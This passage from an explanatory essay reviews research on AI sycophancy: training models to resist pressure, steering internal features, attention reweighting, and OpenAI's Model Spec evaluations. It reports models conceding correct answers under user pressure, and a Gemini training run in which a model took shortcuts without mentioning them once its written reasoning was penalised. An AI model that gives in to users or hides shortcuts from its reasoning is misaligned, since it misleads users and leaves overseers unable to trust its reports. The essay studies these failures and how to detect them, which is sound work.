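But the balanced training may not have taught models to judge arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of a smaller model's decisions to switch or keep its answer from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference, which is good. But a model that relies on the probabilities it already assigns will do badly on a proposal that is unusual and right. Trivia questions also have known answers, unlike the question of whether the researcher's penalty would work.

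Ma and colleagues later had less success with a similar approach. They trained four small models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. In one case, training a model only to resist pressure cut unjustified changes by 33 points but also cut justified ones by about 50. Training on both helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still didn't improve together. Qwen3-8B rarely gave way to begin with, and training it to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four datasets. These problems may arise partly because the two behaviours depend on many of the same model components, so changing one tends to change the other.

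### Adjusting the model from inside

A developer can also change a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, looked for parts of this activity that track sycophancy. They had a model rewrite neutral replies to be more sycophantic in three steps, and less sycophantic in another three. They broke down the activity in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B into about 65,000 features and picked out those that grew stronger with each step in either direction. Finally, they switched off features linked to sycophancy while Llama wrote new replies.

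On a scale where 0 means no sign of sycophancy, the steered model scored 0.33 on average. An older steering method scored 0.43, but the model also scored 0.33 when it was just told not to be sycophantic. The test used only 50 scenarios and the results varied widely, so small differences mean little. The scale measures only whether a reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing, so a steered assistant could score well and still ignore a researcher who finds a real bug.

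He and colleagues first had a model quote the parts of a message that only apply pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. When the model answered, they reduced its attention to the pressure and increased its attention to the information. In the hardest cases, the user insisted on one answer while a document supported another. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the document in 58.2% of these cases, up from 44.0%, and followed the user in 5.5%, down from 22.5%.

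However, the documents in those cases were deliberately false, and He and colleagues marked a model correct when it followed them. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model uses what it reads, but an assistant that scored perfectly would believe a fabricated study. A research assistant also needs to check whether the evidence is sound.

### What OpenAI's behaviour tests can measure

A developer can check for pushback before each release, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts for testing whether models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. The prompts cover 225 requirements, and each has a short note on what counts as following the rule. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses the note and the Model Spec to score each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

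GPT-4o passed 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute figures, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. All three models are now old.

Such a test can show whether a model states its disagreement openly and then respects the user's decision, but not whether the objection was right, because nobody runs an experiment to find out. It also has fewer than three prompts per requirement on average. By the formula used earlier for random checks, a model that passed all three prompts for a requirement could still violate it in up to 63% of similar conversations. The prompts are short, everyday exchanges and don't include agents doing tasks, so the four-cell test would have to cover what an assistant does after it has read a log and can change the code.

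### When training changes only what a model admits

Penalising sycophantic thoughts in a model's written reasoning may hide the sycophancy without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated its success. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

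The same could happen with pushback. In the long arguments described earlier, a model's reasoning often still contained the right answer after its reply had conceded the point. If a developer penalised that mismatch, the model might learn to omit the right answer from its reasoning and still concede, and people would lose one of the few signs that it was giving in.

A developer can compare the assistant's behavior in matched cases instead of relying on its account of its own reasoning. For example, the developer can give it the same log entry twice, once with a neutral request and once with a request from a researcher who says she loves the idea. If the assistant's estimate is consistently higher in the second case, her enthusiasm is influencing it, regardless of the written reasoning. The developer can also compare the code from the two runs to see whether the assistant chose a sensible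 weight for the penalty in both.
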